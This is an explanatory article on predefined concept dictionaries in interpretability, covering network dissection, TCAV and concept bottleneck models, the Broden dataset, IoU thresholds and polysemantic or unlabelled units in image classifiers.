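# Predefined concept dictionaries in network dissection, TCAV and concept bottleneck models

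## What is a predefined concept dictionary, and why use one to explain a network?

A predefined concept dictionary is a set of properties, such as "striped", "wheel" or "lamp", that people choose and illustrate with labelled examples before they examine a neural network. Researchers use it to describe what happens inside the network in words instead of raw numbers. The practice is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and why they produce their outputs.

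Three methods, all first tried on image networks, have shaped the use of predefined concept dictionaries. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced network dissection, which matches single components of a trained network to listed concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how a trained network's prediction responds to a concept the user supplies. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) made the list part of the network, which has to predict the listed concepts before it predicts anything else. The word "predefined" sets these methods apart from a later family that searches a network for candidate concepts and leaves people to name them afterwards.

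### Layers, units and activation maps

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function, as Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. A learning algorithm sets the weights by comparing the network's predictions with the right answers and adjusting them, a little at a time, in the direction that should reduce the error.

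Suppose such a network sorts photographs by the kind of place they show, and "bedroom" is one of its possible answers. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier of this sort with 365 scene categories and 13 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer consists of filters, and each filter computes the same small weighted sum at every position of its input. This produces a grid of numbers, one per position, called an activation map. A filter and its map together count as one unit, also called a channel. The last convolutional layer of that classifier has 512 units, so a bedroom photograph produces 512 activation maps there. The grid is much coarser than the photograph but keeps its layout, so high numbers in the top left of a map correspond to something in the top left of the photograph.

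If a unit activates strongly only on the bedside lamps in many photographs, a person would probably call it a lamp unit. Bau and colleagues opened their 2017 paper with a table-lamp unit from a network trained to classify places. The network learned from scene labels and was never given labels for lamps.

A network *f* can be split at one layer into a part *h*, which turns a photograph *x* into that layer's activations *z*, and a part *g*, which turns *z* into class scores, so *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to describe all three methods in one notation. All three are attempts to relate *z* to concepts.

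### Directions and linear classifiers

A concept need not sit in one unit. Imagine a layer with only three units, which respond to pillows, headboards and windows, and take the average activation of each. Photograph A gives (1.5, 0.5, 0.2) and photograph B gives (0.3, 1.0, 2.0). Now choose the weights (0.8, 0.6, 0), multiply each activation by its weight and add. A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.84. With a cut-off at 1, this combination puts "bed" in A and leaves it out of B, while the headboard unit alone would have ranked the two photographs the other way round. (The numbers are invented.)

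A set of weights like this is called a direction. If we treat the activations as a point in a space with one axis per activation, the weights define a line through that space, and the score measures how far along the line the point lies. A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and the others 0. Bau and colleagues noted in 2017 that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units, but they scored single units because they wanted to measure how cleanly a network separates concepts from one another.

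A linear classifier consists of a direction and a cut-off, both fitted to examples. To fit one for beds, researchers record the layer's activations for photographs with and without beds, then adjust the weights until the cut-off separates the two groups as well as possible. The boundary between the groups is a flat surface, and the direction is perpendicular to it, pointing to the side with the beds. Kim and colleagues call this perpendicular vector a concept activation vector (CAV). They fit it on the whole layer, including every position of every map, so for example a layer with 512 units and a 14 by 14 grid gives a vector with 100,352 entries. When researchers fit a linear classifier only to find out whether a layer carries information about a concept, they call it a linear probe.

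### How examples define a concept

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of the field, treats a concept as a notion that people can describe in natural language and attach as a label to an image or part of one. Kůr and colleagues formally treat it as a function that assigns every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Nobody can write down that function for a concept like "lamp", so researchers use labelled examples instead. A label can be a yes or no for the whole photograph, an outline around the lamp's pixels, or a grade on a scale.

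To match a network's activations to concepts, researchers run it on a set of labelled images called the probe dataset. Bau and colleagues assembled one in 2017, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, most of them labelled at the level of individual pixels. To set its vocabulary, they merged synonyms, kept only labels with at least ten sample images, and dropped distinctions of position, so a pixel from the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". A comparison with Broden therefore can't identify a unit as a detector of left legs, even if that is what it responds to.

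Other dictionaries are smaller and serve one purpose. Kim and colleagues found that 30 images per concept, collected with a search engine, were enough for one of their tests. An analyst can also add a concept at any time. A concept bottleneck model needs more labelling because its training images must have values for every concept. Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, for a bird classifier.

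Defining a concept by examples can go wrong even when every label is correct. Freiesleben describes a set of basketball pictures in which the basketballs happen to be the only orange things. A classifier that separates these pictures from the rest may have found the direction for "orange" rather than "basketball", and its accuracy on the set would not show which.

### Where the list enters

Network dissection uses the concept dictionary after training, as a source of names for the network's units. The researcher runs the unchanged bedroom classifier on the probe dataset and compares each unit's high-activation regions with the labelled regions for every concept. This gives some of the units a name, such as "lamp" or "wood".

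TCAV also leaves the trained network unchanged, but it starts from a concept the user names. A user who wonders whether lamps matter to "bedroom" collects pictures of lamps, fits a direction for lamps in the network's activations, and tests whether the bedroom score rises when the activations shift along it. This works even if the lamp concept is spread over many units.

Koh and colleagues build the concept list into the network. They resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and train each neuron to match its concept's labels. The later layers learn to predict the class from those neurons alone. In a bedroom classifier, the layer might have neurons for "bed", "lamp" and "wardrobe". If a person sees that the model has wrongly predicted "no bed", they can correct that value and recompute the predicted class. This is called concept intervention.

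Network dissection and TCAV work on networks that are already trained, and the concepts need not appear in the original task's class labels. Both methods depend on the network having learned the concepts on its own, and Koh and colleagues point out that such methods can fail when it has not. A concept bottleneck model avoids this dependence, but it requires training a new network with concept labels.

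### Why heat maps did not suffice

Before these methods, the usual explanation of an image classifier's decision was a heat map, also called a saliency map. One common kind colours each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the class score. For a bedroom photograph, the map might highlight the bedside table, but the network could be relying on the lamp, on warm light, on any round shape, or on the edge of a headboard behind the table. *CRAFT*, a 2022 paper on finding concepts without labels, says that such maps show "where" the model looks but not "what" it sees there, and Bau and colleagues drew the same contrast in 2020.

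Kim and colleagues had two further complaints about heat maps. Each map covers one picture, so anyone who wants to know about bedrooms in general has to inspect many maps and form an impression. The user also cannot choose which concept a map picks up, for example to find out how much lamps matter. Schwalbe, writing from the car industry, adds that people who assess safety want to check a network against things already known, for instance that eyes usually belong to something that can move. For that they need statements about the network's internal representation that hold across many inputs. New papers, including *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), still introduce their work by contrasting it with heat maps.

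### Two vector spaces and the map between them

Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as a function from one vector space to another. The state of a network lies in the first space, *E*ₘ, whose axes correspond to things like pixel values and activations. People work in the second, *E*ₕ, whose axes correspond to an unknown set of human-interpretable concepts. When the function is linear, Kim and colleagues call this linear interpretability. A CAV is one small piece of such a function. For example, the CAV for "striped" takes a point among the activations and returns a position on the "striped" axis.

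They did not expect the function to be complete. They wrote that it may fail to explain some aspects of *E*ₘ and "will unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts" in *E*ₕ. Missing human concepts are the milder problem, since users can always add one by supplying a new set of examples. Unexplained aspects of *E*ₘ are harder to address with a list of concepts, because people can't collect examples of something they haven't noticed.

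Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, has since co-written two papers on how machine concepts may differ from human ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe what machines represent and what humans know as two overlapping regions, and argue that interpretability has mostly tried to "shoehorn" the first into the overlap. They searched for concepts outside human knowledge in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught what they found to four top grandmasters, who afterwards chose AlphaZero's moves more often in positions that called for those concepts. The study is small, but it suggests that people can learn a concept that is missing from every existing list. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) go further and start from the unproven premise that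 even concepts that seem to be shared would turn out to differ on close inspection. In their view, a unit that tracks sentiment deserves a new word, because calling it "sentiment" invites people to assume it matches the human concept in full.

### The assumption behind all three methods

Dissection, TCAV and bottleneck models all assume that some of what a network represents, or can learn to represent, matches concepts people can name. There is good evidence for some overlap. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports strong evidence of human chess concepts in AlphaZero. An image classifier might learn human concepts from human labels, but AlphaZero had no such labels. The size of the overlap is still an open question. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He cites images that a classifier gets wrong after a change too slight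 for people to see, and he speculates that there are more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) finds the assumption that networks represent human concepts, often unstated, in research on sparse autoencoders, which are newer tools that learn large sets of directions from activations without concept labels.

The assumption has separate parts, and one can fail while the others hold. The first is that the dictionary includes the concept. Bau and colleagues noted in 2017 that a unit matching an understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. If the bedroom classifier has a unit for patterned bedspreads and the dictionary has no such entry, the unit looks meaningless or gets the label of a similar concept.

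The network must also encode the concept in a form that the method can detect. Dissection needs a single unit whose high activations fall in the concept's region, and TCAV needs a direction that a linear classifier can find. Schut and colleagues, who also rely on directions, call linearity a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and accept that they may miss concepts encoded in other ways. On Koh and colleagues' bird task, linear probes on an ordinary network got 9.3% of concept values wrong, against 3.1% to 3.4% for their bottleneck models. The probes' higher error could mean that the ordinary network lacks some of the information or that it holds it in a nonlinear form.

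Finally, the network has to use the concept. A probe may find "lamp" in the activations of a bedroom classifier even if removing that information would not change the bedroom score. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. Under Freiesleben's definition, a part of a model represents a concept only if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or altering that part changes the concept's role in the prediction. The two conditions call for different tests, and *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) reports both on a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex. The program mostly encoded and used the concepts that human players care about, but did less of both for "dead cells", places where a move is wasted.

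The label predictor in a concept bottleneck model receives only the concept values. This guarantees that the model relies on the number in the "bed" position, but whether that number carries information only about beds depends on how the model was trained.

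## How does network dissection match single units to labelled concepts?

To name a unit, Bau and colleagues treat its activation map as a rough outline of where something appears in an image. They then score each concept in Broden by how well the outline matches that concept's labelled pixels.

### The Broden dataset

Broden pools five older image collections. ADE20K contributes scenes, objects and parts of objects, Pascal-Context adds more objects, and Pascal-Part adds more parts. Materials come from OpenSurfaces and textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. For colours, software labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names. MIT CSAIL (2017), the laboratory behind the method, reports in its conference slides that Broden has 63,305 images.

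| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What one label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

Bau and colleagues wanted every concept to correspond to an English word. They merged synonyms but blocked 29 that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". Their minimum of ten images per concept is low, and the average scene has only 38 images. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) introduced a stricter version of Broden, called Broden+, to train a network. Broden+ keeps an object only if it appears in at least 50 images and covers at least 50,000 pixels, and a part only if it appears in at least 20 images. That left 57,095 images.

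The category counts in the table add up to 1,376, not 1,197. The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), prints the same counts beside "a total of 1197 classes". The totals probably differ because some words belong to several categories. "Door", for example, could be an object in a room and a part of a car. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released picks a "primary category" for each label, the one where the label covers most, which would be unnecessary if no label had more than one category. The 1,197 would then be the number of distinct labels.

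Researchers still use Broden. *Probing the Probes* (2025) takes 148 object concepts and their pixel masks from it. But the labels are not always right. *Hide and Seek* (2026) got inconsistent results with a repackaged version made of image crops, then manually checked the concepts that its image encoder recognised worst. It found wrong annotations for 27 of 170 concepts and dropped them. Some of these errors may come from the repackaging, so the figure does not apply directly to the original dataset.

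### From activation map to label

The first step is to run the network on every Broden image *x* and record the activation map *A*ₖ(*x*) of each unit *k*.

Bau and colleagues then set a cut-off *T*ₖ for each unit. They pool the unit's activations from every position in every image and choose *T*ₖ so that 0.5% of them lie above it. On a layer with a 14 by 14 grid, a unit produces about 12.4 million activations over Broden, and about 62,000 of these exceed the cut-off. Because the share is fixed, the cut-off adjusts to the scale of each unit's activations. The positions above the cut-off need not be spread evenly over the images, and a good lamp unit would have most of them in photographs with lamps.

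Network dissection then enlarges the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. The pixels where the enlarged map is at least *T*ₖ form the unit's mask, *M*ₖ(*x*).

For each concept *c*, Broden has its own mask *L*꜀(*x*) of labelled pixels. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the images before the division:

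IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|

The sums run only over images that have at least one label in the same category as *c*, because Broden's source datasets label different things. A texture photograph may show a lamp, but its objects are unlabelled, so if the sums included it, a lamp unit's correct response would count as a mistake.

If the IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. If a unit passes for several concepts, Bau and colleagues keep the one with the highest IoU. To rate a whole layer, they count the different concepts its units detect and call this the number of unique detectors. Five lamp units add one to this number. The sample plotting script in their released code instead counts unique detectors separately in each category and adds the results, so a unit that passes for both an object and a colour can contribute twice.

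### How much overlap is an IoU of 0.04?

Suppose that, over all the images, a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 4,000, and they share 200. Their union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 200 = 4,800 pixels, and the IoU is 200/4,800 = 0.042. The unit counts as a detector for the concept, although only 20% of its mask lies on the concept and the mask covers only 5% of the concept's area.

The overlap is still about ten times what chance would produce. If the unit's 1,000-pixel mask covers 0.5% of all pixels, the total is 200,000 pixels and the concept covers 2% of them. A mask of the same size placed at random would share about 20 pixels with the concept, while this unit's mask shares 200. So an IoU of 0.04 is decent evidence that the unit's activations are related to the concept, but weak evidence that the concept's name describes the unit.

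Good detectors score much higher. The lamp unit in the MIT CSAIL slides has an IoU of 0.12, while a unit that scores 0.02 for "car" is given as an example of a poor match. Bau and colleagues' project page shows units for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. Even 0.293 is a loose fit for a system built to outline objects. At that score, two masks of equal area would each share about 45% of their pixels with the other.

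Bau and colleagues did not derive the IoU threshold of 0.04. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors in every network but leave the ranking of networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks but does little to show whether a particular unit's label is justified. Scores have stayed low in more recent work with richer labels. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) searches for the best combination of concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". One unit gets "highway and not sky, or bridge" with an IoU of 0.044, and many of the other listed scores lie between 0.02 and 0.06.

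The 0.5% cut-off also affects the labels. If a concept covers an eighth of all the pixels, a 0.5% mask that lies entirely inside it gets an IoU of 0.005/0.125 = 0.04 and cannot pass. Common colours are therefore at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues varied the cut-off between 0.25% and 4% and found that looser values gave units more general labels, such as colours, textures and large regions. With a loose cut-off, the best label was "brown" for both a unit that responds most strongly to paintings and one that responds most strongly to horses. That label is also accurate, but Zhou and colleagues chose the tight cut-off to see what a unit is most selective for. A dissection label therefore describes a unit's strongest responses and may leave out much of what it does at ordinary levels of activation.

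### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), after training it on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. In an earlier study, people had looked at the image patches that activate each unit most and written short phrases to describe them. New raters, recruited on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, checked these phrases, and a unit counted as interpretable if they accepted its phrase. For each interpretable unit, raters then saw 15 images with the activating patches highlighted, together with either the human phrase or the dissection label. Without being told where the words came from, they voted on whether the words described most of the patches.

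| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase judged descriptive | Dissection label judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages leave out the units that people could not describe, which make up about a quarter of conv5. The comparison also favours the human phrases somewhat, because it includes only units whose phrases raters had accepted. The gap at conv1 is still large, and Bau and colleagues attribute it to Broden having few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect.

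Zhou and colleagues split the ratings by type of concept. At conv5, dissection labels did well on scene units (86%, against 81% for the human phrases) and fairly well on object units (75% against 90%). They did badly on texture units (39% against 96%), though there were only 23 of these.

In some of the disagreements, both labels describe the same patches. The algorithm labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people wrote "windows". The difference matters for understanding the network, because a unit that detects horizontal lines should also respond to window blinds. Fifteen patches may not be enough to tell which label is right.

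### Rotating the units

Naming single units makes sense only if they are more interpretable than other directions in a layer. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that individual units were no more interpretable than random weighted combinations of units, and Bau and colleagues took this as their default assumption. If it were true, naming units would reveal nothing particular about the network's own components.

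"Network Dissection" tested whether the match between units and concepts depends on the choice of axes by rotating a layer. If a layer has only a pillow unit and a headboard unit, with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 for some photograph, turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces these with two mixtures, (1.5 + 0.5)/√2 = 1.41 and (0.5 − 1.5)/√2 = −0.71. Neither mixture measures pillows alone, but turning the axes back recovers 1.5 and 0.5 exactly.

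Bau and colleagues did the same with the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5, using a random rotation *Q* that makes every new variable a mixture of the old units. They then dissected the new variables as if they were units and found 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the angle grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 (scene photographs in 365 categories) and one on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs of objects). The number of detectors dropped in both, and more steeply in the Places365 network, which had more detectors to begin with.

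The result supports the claim that, under this score, the learned axes line up with nameable concepts far better than random axes do. That is a good reason to look at units, and it contradicts the default assumption, at least for this network and this score.

Rotating a layer does not remove information from it. If *h*(*x*) is the original layer, *Q* the rotation and *g* the rest of the network, the rotated layer is *r* = *Qh*(*x*), and *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*) gives the same outputs as before because *Q*ᵀ undoes *Q*. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that classified Places365 scenes with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the top layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without rotation and to 51.7% with it. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability, in their sense, has to be measured separately from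 how well a layer separates classes.

The result also does not show that units are the best directions available, because random directions are a weak baseline. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) trained 512 directions in ResNet18, a more recent type of image classifier, and applied the same 0.04 test to them. 407 directions passed, covering 269 different concepts, 165 of them scenes.

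After the rotation, about a fifth as many unique detectors remained among the random mixtures of units, so a direction that training did not favor can still pass the threshold. A single match just above 0.04 is therefore weak evidence that the unit is dedicated to that concept.

### What changes the number of detectors?

Bau and colleagues compared networks using one number per layer. Within AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the labels at conv1 and conv2, and more objects and parts appear at conv5. In the last convolutional layer, where detectors are most common, the image classifier ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet between ResNet and VGG.

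Both papers attribute this to depth, but the networks also differ in layer size. The ResNet layer has more than 2,000 units and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count may favour large networks, and when they divided it by the number of units, VGG ranked first. Layer size also made a difference within one architecture. When Bau and colleagues tripled conv5 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, many more unique detectors appeared and accuracy dropped by half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors.

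The training task affected the number and kind of detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, which Bau and colleagues attribute to scenes being made up of many objects. They also dissected self-supervised networks, which train without human labels on tasks such as reordering shuffled pieces of an image or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none had nearly as many detectors as the networks trained on labels. A network that learned to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never saw colour in its input. Bau and colleagues suggest that units learn to represent the concepts a task requires. It is also possible that the self-supervised networks learned regularities that Broden has no labels for, and counting detectors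 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Retraining three times from different random starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors, so the count does not depend much on the starting weights. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the rescaling makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes during training, which would have much the same effect as their random rotation. ResNet also uses batch normalisation and still ranks first, so other design features can outweigh the effect.

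The concept matched to a unit can also change when training continues on new data. When Zhou and colleagues trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet further on Places365, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept. Most of the other 117 changed to a concept with some visual similarity to the old one, such as shape (47 units) or texture (31). One unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector.

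The labels can also help explain single predictions. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations, so each unit adds its activation times a weight to the class score. They then listed the units that added most. For a photograph of gardening misclassified as "cutting vegetables", the list included a unit labelled "table" that had responded to the ground. This breakdown of the score is exact only for a linear classifier placed directly on the units. By 2020, Bau and colleagues were testing how much the output depends on units elsewhere in a network by switching small groups of them on and off.

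## What does it mean when a unit matches no concept in the dictionary?

Network dissection leaves a unit without a label when none of Broden's 1,197 concepts reaches an IoU above 0.04 with it. Such a unit may respond to something Broden has no word for, a combination of listed concepts, several unrelated things, or nothing in particular. It may also carry a small part of many concepts that the network spreads over a whole layer. The low score doesn't distinguish between these cases. It is worth checking first whether the cut-offs allowed a match at all, which takes only arithmetic.

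### Concepts that the cut-offs rule out

Suppose a unit's mask covers a share *a* of the pixels and a concept covers a share *f*. The area they have in common cannot exceed the smaller of the two, and the area they cover together cannot be less than the larger. So

IoU ≤ min(*a*, *f*) / max(*a*, *f*)

Bau and colleagues fix *a*, the fraction of pixels in a unit's mask, at about 0.005, and they match a unit to a concept only if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a concept covers a fraction *f* of the pixels and is larger than the mask, the IoU can be at most 0.005/*f*. A concept that covers 20% of the pixels can therefore reach only 0.025, even if the whole mask lies on it, and no concept that covers 12.5% or more can pass. For a concept smaller than the mask, the IoU can be at most *f*/0.005, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot pass either.

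Between these limits, the test is much stricter for some concepts than for others. If the mask has area *a*, the concept has area *f*, and a share *p* of the mask lies on the concept, the IoU is *pa*/(*a* + *f* − *pa*). An IoU of 0.04 therefore requires *p* = (1 + *f*/*a*)/26.

| Concept's share of the pixels | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
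| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | no share is enough |

This calculation ignores the fact that dissection sets the 0.5% cut-off on the coarse activation map but draws the mask on the enlarged one. Enlarging the map mixes each position with its neighbours by interpolation. A lone position just above the cut-off therefore shrinks to a small patch, while one far above it can spread into its lower neighbours, so the mask may cover somewhat more or less than 0.5% of the pixels.

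The restriction to images with a label in the concept's category can matter more, because *a* and *f* are then measured only on those images. If those images make up a tenth of Broden and contain all of a unit's strong activations, the mask covers 5% of their pixels, and the ceiling for a concept that fills 20% of them rises from 0.025 to 0.25. The restriction doesn't raise the ceiling for colours, since every image has colour labels. Eleven colours share all the pixels, so the average colour covers about 9%, and a unit needs roughly three quarters of its mask on such a colour to pass.

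In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found that lowering the activation cut-off favoured some categories of label over others. They warn that a method restricted to the highest activations can flag a layer as uninterpretable although its lower activations match concepts well, or as interpretable although they match poorly. Preliminary experiments also suggested that networks use several ranges of activation in their decisions. They instead sort each unit's non-zero activations into clusters, from low to high, and look for the best label for each cluster.

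In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) report scores for five such ranges, using the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365 and labels that combine up to three concepts. With human-drawn masks, the average IoU fell steadily from 0.219 in the lowest range to 0.070 in the highest. Low ranges probably cover many more pixels, and by the formula above a larger mask can reach a higher IoU with large concepts, so these scores don't show that weak activations are easier to interpret.

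### Combinations of listed concepts

A unit that responds to tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts may overlap only weakly with each of them. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended dissection to such units by joining concepts into formulas with "and", "or" and "not". Their beam search starts from the best single concepts, adds one more concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats.

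Mu and Andreas labeled units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using formulas built from 1,105 concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts, as in ordinary dissection, to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Unit 106 had an IoU of 0.05 with the label "bullring", 0.12 with a three-concept formula and 0.17 with a ten-concept formula. The ten-concept formula describes sports fields in general, except football fields.

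A unit belongs in this group if a short formula raises its score a lot and makes sense to a person. The rise alone is weaker evidence than it looks. La Rosa and colleagues point out that longer formulas can increase the IoU artificially, because each added concept is another chance to fit the particular images in the probe dataset. Scoring the formulas on new images, or running the same search on random mixtures of units, would show how much of the 68% comes from these extra chances to fit.

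The search can also miss a good formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* notes that a beam search does not guarantee the best one, and estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. A unit that scores badly after a beam search may have a better description that the search discarded early.

### Words the dictionary lacks

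Bau and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a unit scores badly if Broden lacks its concept. Mu and Andreas's results give an idea of how often this happens. They inspected 128 random units, whether or not these matched a concept, along with their ten-concept formulas, and judged that 88 had learned something meaningful. For 50 of these, the formula listed related things, such as kinds of tower. Another ten responded to a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that is not blue.

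The remaining 28 units, 22% of the sample, had formulas that combined words with no obvious connection, although each unit's images had something visible in common. One formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape", all things that have vertical rails. The unit turned out to detect vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Missing labels are a plausible reason for many of these odd formulas.

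*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) describes a similar unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. It scored on "sheep", "horse" and "cow", and appeared to respond to the torsos of grazing animals.

To confirm that a concept is missing from the dictionary, researchers can add it and score the unit again. This used to require someone to outline the new concept in thousands of images. La Rosa and Gilpin replace the human outlines with those of an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which marks any object a user names. In their test on the 512 ResNet18 units, the machine-made masks gave an average IoU of 0.212 in the lowest activation range and 0.079 in the highest, compared with 0.219 and 0.070 for human labels. Both versions used the same list of words, so the test shows that machine-made masks can replace human ones, but not how many unmatched units would match a concept if new words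 were added.

An analyst who tries enough new words will probably find one that passes the 0.04 IoU threshold by luck. A convincing case for a missing concept therefore requires choosing the word using one set of images and getting a good score on a different set.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Mu and Andreas classified the other 40 units, 31% of their sample, as polysemantic, meaning they respond to at least some unrelated concepts. One unit that contributes strongly to the class "clean room" also detects ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". This test is better evidence than the formula alone because it shows that the unrelated response can affect the output.

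Whether we call a unit polysemantic or say the dictionary lacks a word for it depends on whether a person can find what its inputs have in common. Bau and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. They describe it as a generalisation, presumably because the shapes are alike, but someone who knew only the labels might call it polysemantic. The 31% is also a judgement by two researchers looking at images, and others might judge differently.

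A polysemantic unit can still match a concept. Suppose a unit divides its mask equally among five unrelated concepts, each covering 2% of the pixels. Each concept gets 20% of the mask, slightly more than the 19% needed for a match, and the IoU is 0.042. Dissection labels the unit with the highest-scoring concept and drops the other four. If each concept covered 5% of the pixels, the same unit would match none of them. Many polysemantic units may therefore be among those that dissection has labelled, and counting unmatched units would miss them.

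To study how concepts share units, Fong and Vedaldi found the best unit for each concept. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15% of the units were each the best for at least 20 concepts.

### Concepts spread over many units

The network may also represent a concept by a pattern across a layer rather than by a single unit. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel labels. For each concept, they applied the 0.5% cut-off to every unit in a layer and learned weights for the resulting masks so that their weighted sum would outline the concept. They then compared this weighted sum with the best single unit for the concept on new images.

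The combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. For some colours it was up to four times better. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of units in the fifth layer, performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses the 16-unit version as a baseline for object concepts.

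Combinations did worse than a single unit mostly on concepts with few training images or very small objects, and Fong and Vedaldi attribute these cases to overfitting and unstable training. The true share of concepts that benefit from several units may therefore be higher than 75.7%. But "at least as well" includes ties, and a single unit is a special case of a combination, so one would expect a well-trained combination to have a modest advantage.

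More telling is the comparison between types of network. Combining units improved scores two- to fourfold in networks trained on labels, and five- to sixfold in self-supervised ones. Bau and colleagues had found few object detectors in self-supervised networks. Fong and Vedaldi's result suggests that these networks do encode many Broden concepts but spread them over more units. (Part of the larger gain may simply come from the lower starting point.)

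Training can cause this kind of spreading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports that applying dropout at a rate of one half to AlexNet's fifth layer sharply reduced the number of interpretable units there, but reduced accuracy by only 2%.

When a concept is spread across several units, a unit that helps encode it can be recognised by its weight in the learned combination. In Fong and Vedaldi's data, a unit's weight for a concept usually rose with its IoU for that concept, and from the third layer on the correlation was significant for about 80% of concepts. An IoU of 0.02 may therefore reflect a small but real contribution. They also found that many units were never the best choice for any concept, and they suggest that such units probably do not help detect highly discriminative features. That seems too strong, since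 a unit could be second best for dozens of concepts.

### Units with nothing to name

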